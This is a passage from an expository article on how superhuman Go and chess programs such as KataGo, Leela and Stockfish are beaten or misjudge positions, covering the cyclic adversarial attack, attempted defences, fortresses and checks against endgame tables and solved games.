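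More search helps KataGo. The team's Go expert picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win its game. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. In a sample of its wins, KataGo's last chance came, on average, about six moves before the capture when KataGo had 1,600 visits and about eight moves before when it had ten million. When the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search each one with a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

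### A weak spot, not stronger play

The adversary that beats KataGo is itself a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the lead researcher and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team then let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, not a human's. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some older versions of KataGo.

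The adversary loses badly when its trap fails. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has almost nothing left if KataGo's ring survives. The project's page of sample games, *Cyclic attack*, includes four losses to KataGo with search, by 127.5 to 282.5 points.

KataGo's estimates of its own chances are further evidence of a specific fault. In games it lost, KataGo typically put its winning chances above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often only one move before the capture. Until about 40 or 50 moves before the end, KataGo's estimates in these games were far less accurate than in self-play. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed high after its mistake against Lee Sedol, but only for a few moves.

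An early version of KataGo was less vulnerable than the strongest version to some of the adversary's attacks. The expert who reviewed the games suspected that the early version hadn't detected the traps either. It played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its large groups. Dropping these moves made KataGo much stronger overall, but may have left it more exposed to a trap it couldn't detect.

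### Humans carry out the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. According to *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win.

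He also beat the same program after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would be practically certain to beat any opponent. KataGo still lost, because the extra stones did not correct its judgement of the ring.

Pelrine also beat KataGo when it was using 100,000 visits per move. By move 36 he had set up his inner group, and by move 95 KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around it. KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

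The attack takes some skill at Go, because a human attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. But other players have since used it against several top programs, so Pelrine's results probably didn't depend on unusual talent.

### Other Go programs

The adversary did much worse when it played two other superhuman programs without being retrained. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of their games against these programs, so these results are remarkable for a novice-level player.

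The adversary's win rates against the other programs were low largely because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its opponents' moves. Pelrine, who could adapt, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000 visits. The adversary had played Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, so the two win rates are not directly comparable, but Pelrine's wins show that Leela Zero shares the weakness. People have also used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai.

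### What happens inside the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network may count the liberties of a ring-shaped group more than once. Its layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points on the board, so a count of liberties could build up as it passes from stone to stone. This works for a group with two ends, but in a ring the count can go all the way around and add the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn the exception.

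Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop itself was the problem by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, they broke the loop by changing the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most a point and did not affect the best move or the safety of any group. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the loop causes the network's errors.

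The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, for intact and broken rings. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (separate streams of information) differed across the entire board. Earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels also differed between this version of KataGo and a later one trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken.

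These findings show where the network treats rings differently, but they don't confirm Wu's explanation. The researchers examined only a few positions and did not test whether altering the channels would improve KataGo's judgement. They also warn that the problem may start in an earlier layer and only become clearly visible at layer 26.

### Was KataGo efficient before anyone knew the plan?

By Arbital's definition, whether KataGo was efficient relative to people depends on which of its errors they could have predicted. Nobody is known to have had a reliable plan for beating KataGo this way before 2022, so it may have been efficient relative to what people knew then, at least for this weakness. But if we also count what people were able to learn, KataGo was never efficient, because the plan was always simple enough for a good amateur to understand and use.

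Once Pelrine knew the plan, he predicted KataGo's mistakes and punished them on his own. A machine found the plan, using an adversary that played about a million training games, so humans should not get credit for the discovery. Arbital's discussion of chess engines considers only the errors that people can detect "personally and without machine assistance", but learning the plan from a machine doesn't affect whether Pelrine's predictions were right, just as a chess player who learns an opening trap from a book still has to play it.

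KataGo probably wasn't fully efficient even given what people knew before the adversary. Michael Dennis, a member of the team, had already constructed a position that KataGo handled badly, and this inspired the project. In a similar handmade position in Wang and colleagues' paper, Black can always win by following a simple rule about which groups to connect, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. A person could predict this error, though it is much less serious than losing a ring because the position looks nothing like a real game.

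Go programs were also known to misjudge ladders often in real play. Ladders are long diagonal chases that beginners learn early, and Wu had added separate code to KataGo to deal with them. Some people may even have noticed that programs overrated rings. The researchers write only that they hadn't known about this weakness before training the adversary, and that nobody had known how to exploit it consistently. Anyone who had noticed it could have predicted the direction of KataGo's error in such positions, so KataGo would already have failed the epistemic half of Arbital's definition relative to that person.

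For three years, KataGo had appeared efficient to almost everyone who used it, mainly because ordinary games rarely tested its judgement of rings. Its users had good reason to trust it over their own opinions in most positions, but its long record was weak evidence that it judged positions with rings correctly.

The episode has changed how some of the people involved describe such programs. Adam Gleave, who led the later research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team now calls them "typically superhuman". Wu called them "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. By then he had added ring positions to KataGo's training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newer adversary still won 56% of its games against the retrained program at 65,536 visits.

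## Attempts to remove KataGo's weak spot

Wu's retraining was the first of three defences that Tom Tseng and colleagues tested in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Most of the team had worked on the original attack. They thought it should be easy to make a program reliable at Go, because the best programs are already far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and a human can easily teach a novice to stop the cyclic attack. But newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

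### What would count as a fix

The team's main requirement was that a program be human-robust, meaning that it never loses through a blunder an ordinary player would avoid. To define this precisely, they imagined an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, such as winning a game the program would have lost.

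Suppose the observer stops a game while KataGo can still save its ring. An amateur who takes over can see that the adversary's stones inside the ring have few liberties, and capture them. The amateur can do this without knowing that KataGo misjudges rings, and might still lose every full game against it. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who capture dead stones out of habit and save the ring by luck. They would stop saving it once they learned that such captures usually waste a move.

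A program can fail this test and still be efficient relative to the same person. Efficiency fails only if the person can predict the errors, but in this test the observer chooses the moment. Even if KataGo was efficient relative to most amateurs before 2022, it was not human-robust against an opponent that could set up a ring. The new test is more lenient in another way, because the team counted only blunders that lose the game.

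Tseng and colleagues also wanted a program that takes a lot of computing power to exploit. They measure this by the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games, often expressed as a fraction of the power used to train the program. A successful attack puts an upper limit on this minimum, but a failed one doesn't show that the minimum is high, because a better training method might have succeeded.

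Their third, more tentative requirement was that a program should quickly overcome its weaknesses when it searches more, so they tested the defended programs at several search settings. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move.

### Training on ring positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from positions that contain a ring under attack. The first were hand-written and based on the original adversary's strategy, and more followed as people playing online found other versions of it. The share of games that start this way grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays these games to the end, so its value network can learn from the results that such rings may die.

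The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

Researchers also found an attack that does not involve a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo adds a stone to a single endangered stone, and the adversary captures both with one move. KataGo would normally capture the adversary's stone in return, but that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids to prevent endless games. The adversary has arranged the stones so that its capture also revives one of its dead groups, and KataGo loses the game as a result.

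The gift attack won 91% of its games at 512 visits. The team estimates that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits, so too little search does not explain the result. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. An ordinary player could avoid the problem by not offering the two stones, for example by connecting them to safety.

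In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. This worked well against those particular adversaries. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536. They stopped training because games against a victim with so much search had come to require a lot of compute. The adversary's win rate was still rising, so a longer run might have done better.

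The larger-ring adversary also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, without having trained against it. The earlier adversary had therefore not found the best attack available, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not by itself show that KataGo became more vulnerable between December and May. The researchers suspect that the earlier adversary had settled on one narrow shape that was hard to improve.

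### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. They started with the 2022 KataGo network, which had no special training on rings, as the victim. In each round, they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

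Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training with, and it also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But victims rarely reached 100%, even though their opponents were poor players that relied on one trick. The last adversary still beat the last victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All of these adversaries attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and location, the surrounding stones, and especially the small group inside it. These differences look slight to a human, and the same defence works against every version. The victims seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general principle.

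The last adversary had developed alongside every version of the victim, an advantage an outsider would lack. The team therefore trained another one, starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings and giving it no access to the intermediate victims. It still learned a cyclic attack. At 512 visits, it won 81% of its games after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the victim and the adversaries from earlier rounds. At the decisive moment, the victim filled its own last liberty, although almost any other move would have been better.

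This attack depended on the victim searching relatively little. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of sample games, gives a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not raise it much. Another new adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits but also failed against deeper searches. Deeper search had not protected the 2022 network, which the original adversary quickly learned to beat at high visit counts. So the nine rounds made the program harder to attack, although the last adversary from those rounds shows that searching more was not a complete defence.

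The defended program also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It won 34% of its games against the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. This is a modest loss for a program so far ahead of humans, and the researchers had accepted in advance that the program might lose some average strength. The larger obstacle was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

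### Replacing the network

The third defence used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the network's design was to blame. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, which Wu had blamed for KataGo's trouble with rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might learn to recognise a ring as a whole.

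Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The project's page *Vision transformer* describes it as just short of superhuman at that setting. A retrained version of the original adversary still won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits, again by attacking rings.

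Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits. The program is not superhuman with so little search, but amateurs can beat this adversary, so it presumably won because the transformer shared some of KataGo's trouble with rings. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The experiment shows that a Go program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, but not that the choice of network makes no difference. The transformer program had the equivalent of only 563 days of training on one V100 processor, compared with more than 20,000 for the KataGo network in the original attack, and the researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, which all the affected programs have in common.

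A separate group had more success with a mixed design. *ResTNet* (2024) alternates transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses, and its developers report that this greatly reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate, which had been about 70%. But Tseng and colleagues point out that this test used existing cyclic positions, and that the mixed network was still vulnerable to some of them. An adversary trained against it might find others.

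### How much the defences helped

The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three search settings. A dash means the table has no figure for that comparison. The compute listed for each attack includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost, as a share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
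| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round program | Last adversary of the nine | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round program | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | – | – | 78% | 467% |

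At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games, but no adversary in the table won more than 75%. Training on rings therefore made KataGo harder to beat at that setting. It was also easy to stop an attack that didn't change, which would matter against an opponent who could only copy a published method.

Attackers who could train a new adversary still had a large advantage. They needed only 9% of KataGo's training compute to beat the May 2024 network in most games, even at 65,536 visits. The 467% figure for the vision transformer is less encouraging than it looks, because most of that compute went into training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 410 processor-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer.

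More search lowered the adversaries' win rates, but not always quickly. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also matched each defended program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The program needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy. The gift attack and the separately trained cyclic attack became less effective faster as search increased, so a user with enough computing power could largely avoid them.

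The researchers reasoned that an amateur could stop the cyclic attacks almost every time, so none of the defended programs was human-robust. Pelrine also reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, including the larger ring against the December 2023 network and the attack on the vision transformer. An expert who had studied the adversary's games could therefore predict KataGo's remaining errors.

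Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program, or updating a program while someone is trying to learn how to beat it. They did not test these ideas on KataGo.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against freshly trained adversaries. Even the May 2024 network was not the strongest available when Tseng and colleagues attacked it. The KataGo project had just released the first of a larger type of network, which the team could not have run without adapting its software.

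According to the notes in KataGo's *Extra Networks*, an unofficial network released in April 2025 may be slightly stronger than the official ones in normal games but may lack some of the latest fixes for particular misjudgements. A user who chose a network by its results in normal games could therefore get one with more blind spots. Neural networks for Go are also still relatively weak at handling very large groups and capturing races, according to the same notes.

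KataGo's developers have also added experimental support for training transformers, a different network design, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, though the playing program could not yet run them. The notes include no test against a new adversary. A transformer version of KataGo might be better at recognising rings if it also trained on the ring positions collected since 2022. The earlier vision transformer's failure is weak evidence of how such a version would perform, because that network had no such special training and far less training overall than KataGo.

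The earlier KataGo networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 had learned to resist older attacks, but each time researchers found a new one by training another adversary. The current networks probably resist the published attacks too, but there is no good reason yet to think that a new adversary would fail. The compute needed to train one and its win rate at a given number of visits are unknown.

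## Chess engines: missed mates, fortresses and contradictory evaluations

Yudkowsky has given two different answers to the question of whether a human can still catch a chess engine making a mistake. In his 2016 essay on AlphaGo, he wrote that chess programs had left the flawed stage years before, and he laughed at the idea that even the smartest human could see a flaw in their play with the naked eye. His scale of ability also dates efficient chess to about 2016. He is more cautious in his Arbital entry on efficiency, where he writes that chess programs are not yet so good that every apparent mistake must be a clever move, and that a human's claim to have found a better move is worth considering.

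The two texts agree that ordinary players should trust the engine and disagree only about grandmasters. One clear case of a grandmaster spotting a real error in an engine's play without a computer would refute the essay, but showing that the engine is inefficient would take a predictable pattern of such errors.

Most of the evidence concerns AlphaZero and two free engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short).

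### Broad search and selective search

Stockfish examines an enormous number of positions and spends very little time on each. It relies on a basic method called alpha-beta search. If it has found that White's first move leads to an equal game, and then finds that Black can answer a second move by winning a rook, it can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because White would never prefer it to the first. Skipping those replies cannot change the engine's choice.

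*Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) explains that Stockfish also takes shortcuts that are less safe. It abandons some lines in which one player is already far behind. It also ranks the moves in each position by how promising they look and searches the lower-ranked ones less deeply, so a reported depth of 30 doesn't mean that Stockfish examined every line for 30 turns. These shortcuts matter less as the search continues, and with unlimited time Stockfish would find the best line. At the end of each line, a small neural network estimates who is ahead.

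Leela follows AlphaZero's design. Its network is much larger and slower than Stockfish's, so Leela examines far fewer positions and depends on the network to pick the right ones. At a tournament in March 2021, Stockfish averaged about 150 million positions a second and Leela about 140,000. When Fluri and colleagues adjusted the two engines to equal strength, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela's 400.

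Both designs have trouble finding a winning move that looks bad at first, because Stockfish searches it less deeply than other moves and Leela may hardly search it.

### A forced mate that Leela missed

Maharaj and colleagues compared the engines on Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several of the world's best players failed to solve it before Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, found the solution during a break in the park.

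White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves. The researchers moved one black knight because Black could escape the mate, though not the loss, in the original position. White starts with a knight check, and on the third move lets Black's king capture the knight.

Stockfish 14 found the mate after a little over 24 minutes on a home-computer processor, having searched nearly 1.9 billion positions. In a run on the original version, the winning move was not among its top five after more than a minute, and Stockfish put Black ahead by the equivalent of nearly three pawns. The mate in the corrected version is 30 turns deep, counting both players' turns, but Stockfish found it only at a reported depth of 37. The researchers think Stockfish probably placed the knight sacrifice late in its move ordering and so searched it less deeply.

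Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate, and at that point it still gave White a 4.9% chance of winning after the correct first move, a check. The researchers estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, allowing for the engines' different hardware. But 92.5% of the positions Leela searched followed a knight capture, and only 7.4% followed the check.

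The policy network explains only part of this imbalance. It gave the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. With equal average values, the search formula would have given the two moves visits roughly in proportion to these probabilities, so the capture would have had about twice as many as the check. It had more than twelve times as many, so most of the gap must have come from a difference in average values. After the check, White seems to be losing until the search reaches the mate, so every visit that stopped short of the mate lowered the check's average.

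When the researchers played the first move, a check, for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. In the full test, Leela searched about 4.4 million positions following the check. If the check had kept its 7.4% share of the search, Leela might have found the mate after about 74 million positions in total, roughly a quarter more than it searched. This is a rough estimate because the share changes as the search grows.

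Maharaj and colleagues conclude that even the strongest programs of this kind have not replicated expert human performance. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one puzzle, which every grandmaster in the room except Tal failed to solve. Tal also knew there was something to find, because a study always has a solution, while a player in a real game doesn't know whether there is one. The researchers suggest that he may have pictured the final mate first and then worked out how to reach it.

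Leela failed to find a forced win that a human had found without a computer. According to *Impartial Games* (2022), it also has trouble with some chess positions in which the winning move depends on parity.

### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw because the stronger side can't break in, despite its extra material. For example, White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king, which sits in the corner where the pawn would become a queen. If that corner is a light square and the bishop moves on dark squares, White can never drive the king out.

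Fortresses are hard for engines because neither side makes progress in them. A player can claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so an engine may have to search a hundred turns ahead to find the draw. A human can stop calculating after noticing that none of the attacking pieces can get in.

The best-known example is the Penrose position, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. But the pawns wall in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king only to light squares, and any other first move loses.

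In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues collected 53 fortresses and similar positions, which they call the Penrose set, and a smaller set of other puzzles that trick engines. They first tested a briefly trained version of AlphaZero, using a million simulations per position. It solved less than 4% of the Penrose set and about 12% of the other puzzles.

The researchers use the Penrose set to measure how accurately AlphaZero evaluates positions, so it can fail on a position without choosing a wrong move. In one position, White has only two legal moves and both draw, so White cannot make a mistake. AlphaZero's value network wrongly predicted a win for White after either move, and the search corrected this to a draw.

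In the original Penrose position, a wrong evaluation is more dangerous. AlphaZero's policy network gave every legal move the same probability. Its value network predicted a win for White, while its search predicted a loss. Both predictions are wrong for the moves that draw, so AlphaZero had little basis for choosing a drawing move.

A wrong evaluation becomes a real error only if it changes the result. Suppose White can either win a second pawn, which lets Black set up a fortress, or keep a one-pawn lead and a winning attack. If the engine gives the first option a 95% chance of winning and the second 85% (invented figures), it will take the pawn and miss the win. If both options led to a fortress, the same misjudgement would not affect the result.

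To find out why AlphaZero failed, Zahavy and colleagues had it start self-play games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. It solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the other puzzles. When they trained it on part of the Penrose set and tested it on the rest, it solved 88%, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only about 12%. So AlphaZero could learn to handle fortresses, but ordinary self-play had probably given it little practice with them, and what it learned did not always carry over to less similar ones. Training KataGo on ring positions had similarly mixed results.

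The researchers also tried to improve AlphaZero without training it on puzzles. They trained one network to play as a team of ten players, with an extra input specifying which player is choosing the move. One player trained only to win. The others also received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. Each player searched a puzzle separately, and a simple rule picked one player's answer, for example the one with the highest estimated value.

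Zahavy and colleagues report that the team of players did significantly better than ordinary AlphaZero across five sets of puzzles, including the Penrose set. One of their measures counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer, which is too generous because in practice nobody would know which player to believe. The selection rule gives a fairer test. The team was also 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in ordinary games, enough to score about 57%. So AlphaZero improved at puzzles without becoming weaker in ordinary games, whereas nine rounds of training against adversaries had made KataGo somewhat weaker.

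The solve rates don't show how often engines misjudge fortresses in real games. Chess players composed or collected these puzzles to trick computers, so a high failure rate is unsurprising. The version of AlphaZero that failed so badly was also much weaker than the fully trained one.

### Contradictory evaluations

Fluri and colleagues looked for wrong evaluations in more ordinary positions. They tested version 0.29 of Leela, with 400 visits per position, on four rules that an amateur can check:

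- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the engine's own preferred move should hardly change the evaluation.
- **Mirrored position.** Swapping the two players' colours and sides should not change the evaluation.
- **Turned board.** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.

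The researchers tested the first three rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the last on 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces and no pawns. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.5 between two evaluations corresponds to a quarter of a point in expected score. The table shows how often the gap exceeded a given size.

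| Rule | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Very small gaps prove little for the first two rules, because evaluations naturally shift a bit as a game nears its end. Large gaps were rare. The recommended-move rule produced a gap above 0.5 in about one position in 3,300, which would be roughly once in 80 games for an engine making 40 such decisions per game.

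Even a large gap between evaluations may not affect the engine's play. The engine cannot choose a wrong move when only one is legal, and positions without pawns seldom come up in master games. The recommended-move rule is the most relevant to mistakes in play. A large gap there can mean that the engine chose a blunder, as Leela did with the rook move that allowed a mating attack, or that it chose a good move but misjudged the position before or after it.

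When Leela searched with eight times as many visits, it had between a third and a seventh as many contradictions, depending on the size of the gap. The researchers also looked for contradictions deliberately. They started with random pawnless positions, kept those with the largest gaps, and combined and altered them over several generations. In a test of Leela with 1,600 visits, this found up to nine times as many large gaps as random sampling. A low failure rate in a random sample may therefore be a poor guide to what someone searching for weak spots could find.

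Leela is probably superhuman at these settings. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts a Leela network with 1,500 visits at about 3,050 Elo, which is above any human player. Fluri and colleagues also consider Leela superhuman at 400 visits.

The researchers also found contradictions in Stockfish 15.1. In 5.1% of positions, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after the move it recommended. This doesn't mean Stockfish was less reliable than Leela, because its evaluations swing more widely. Stockfish rates a win as certain once its estimated chance is high enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced mate. The researchers had also limited Stockfish to 81,000 positions per move, which would take about a sixteenth of a second at the speed it reached on Plaskett's puzzle.

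These contradictions prove that the engines make errors, but they are weak evidence of inefficiency because a person can't use them to predict the direction of an error.

### Leela against endgame tables

Endgame tables give the result with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so they can be used to check whether a move was a mistake. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela 0.27 on endings with three or four pieces. They tested every position in which the choice of move could affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result, so choosing a slower win did not count.

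The table gives the results for Leela's strong network, which dates from 2021. Each side also has a king.

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn, queen or rook against a lone king | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
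| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

With 400 simulations, Leela made 714 mistakes in about 20.7 million positions, or one in 29,000. More than half came in the ending with a pawn on each side. In the queen-against-rook ending, which the researchers examined most closely, search eliminated mistakes when the win or loss was near, leaving only those in longer lines.

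More search usually helped, but not always at first. In one position, the policy network preferred a winning pawn move, but with up to 1,600 simulations Leela chose a king move that only drew. The value network had overrated the position after the king move, and Leela returned to the pawn move for good after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to stop choosing a drawing move.

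Haque and colleagues did not give these positions to human players, so we don't know how many of the 714 mistakes a grandmaster would have avoided. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) found some mistakes that seem easier for humans to spot. They studied endings in which the weaker side's last pawn can often be captured, which human players seldom overlook. Using its network without search, Stockfish 15.1 made 2,388 mistakes in about 932,000 winning positions with a queen and rook against the pawn. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the mistakes but in only 57.5% of the positions Stockfish handled correctly.

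Results without search are a poor guide to how Stockfish plays, because it always searches during a game. The researchers also set its rating to 2,850, far below its full strength. When they let both engines search up to 400 positions in four of the harder sets, the engines made far fewer mistakes.

In real games, engines can also look up endgame results in tablebases. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes an odd result of adding tablebases to an early version. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela would sometimes give away material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebases listed as won. These moves looked like blunders but kept the win, like slack moves in Go. That version also sometimes played losing moves, because it could look up whether a position was won but not how to make progress towards the win.

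### Stockfish in 2025 and 2026

The engines in these tests are now several years old. Stockfish 14, which solved Plaskett's puzzle, came out in July 2021, and version 15.1 in December 2022, according to Computer Chess Index (2026). The index rates version 18, from January 2026, 144 Elo points above version 14 in its fastest games and 102 in its slowest.

Stockfish 17's developers estimate that it analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14, at about the same quality. If that held for Plaskett's puzzle, the 24 minutes would fall to about four.

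The developers report a gain of up to 20 Elo points for Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025. They rate version 18 up to 46 points above version 17, and version 19, released later in 2026, up to 44 points above version 18. But an engine can gain rating points and still have the same trouble with fortresses, because fortresses decide few ordinary games.

According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". The developers credit several changes to the search, including one that corrects evaluations using patterns found during the search. If Stockfish keeps overrating a certain kind of position, for example, it can lower its estimates for similar positions later in the same search. This is a plausible remedy for fortresses, but the notes give no success rate and don't mention the Penrose position.

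Stockfish 19 removed a different weakness by retiring the second, smaller neural network that the engine had used alongside its main one since version 16.1, in 2024. The developers report that this made the engine stronger in positions that the small network had handled poorly. Stockfish had dominated engine tournaments while using both networks, so its results gave little sign of the problem.

Stockfish's developers now train its network on positions that a Leela network has evaluated. This has made Stockfish stronger but less independent of Leela. If Leela's network misjudges a type of position, Stockfish's network may learn the same misjudgement. A user who checks one engine against the other could then get the same wrong answer from both.

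### Are engines efficient relative to grandmasters?

None of these experiments measured whether grandmasters could predict an engine's errors, so they test Yudkowsky's two claims only indirectly. Computers found most of the errors, using endgame tables, consistency checks or deeper search. The errors show that engines are not optimal, but Yudkowsky never claimed that they were.

Fortress puzzles are the best evidence against his essay. Their composers set out to trick engines and could often predict the direction of the error, because an engine tends to overrate the side with more material. Zahavy and colleagues add that humans can solve most of the puzzles that confuse engines, despite being weaker players overall. Some composers may have tried many positions on an engine and kept only those that fooled it. But the principle of a fortress is simple enough that a grandmaster could apply it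 to a new position without a computer. An engine that regularly misjudges fortresses is therefore not epistemically efficient relative to such a player, at least in such positions.

Exploiting this in a game would be much harder than exploiting KataGo's weakness. The grandmaster would have to reach a fortress against a far stronger opponent and would usually gain only a draw, whereas Pelrine won his games outright. Zahavy and colleagues also suggest that chess is transitive, meaning that it has no cycles like rock, paper, scissors. If so, a weak player with one good trick is less likely to beat a top engine at chess than at Go. They propose transitivity only as a possible reason why more elaborate ways of choosing training opponents did not help their program.

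The Arbital entry therefore has the stronger case. Across all legal positions, the engines in these tests were not efficient relative to grandmasters. In positions from ordinary games, with a normal amount of search, they may have been close to efficient, and Stockfish has since become stronger. When a grandmaster objects that an engine's move looks passive, the engine is probably right. An objection that the move allows a fortress deserves more attention, especially if the grandmaster can show that none of the attacking pieces can get in.

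## Solved games: strong programs checked against perfect play

Endgame tables can show whether a chess move is correct only when seven or fewer pieces are left. For some simpler games, researchers have worked out the result of perfect play from the opening position, and sometimes from every position, so they can check even early moves for mistakes.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) defines the value of an unfinished position p, for the player about to move, as

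V(p) = the highest −V(q) among the positions q that one move can reach

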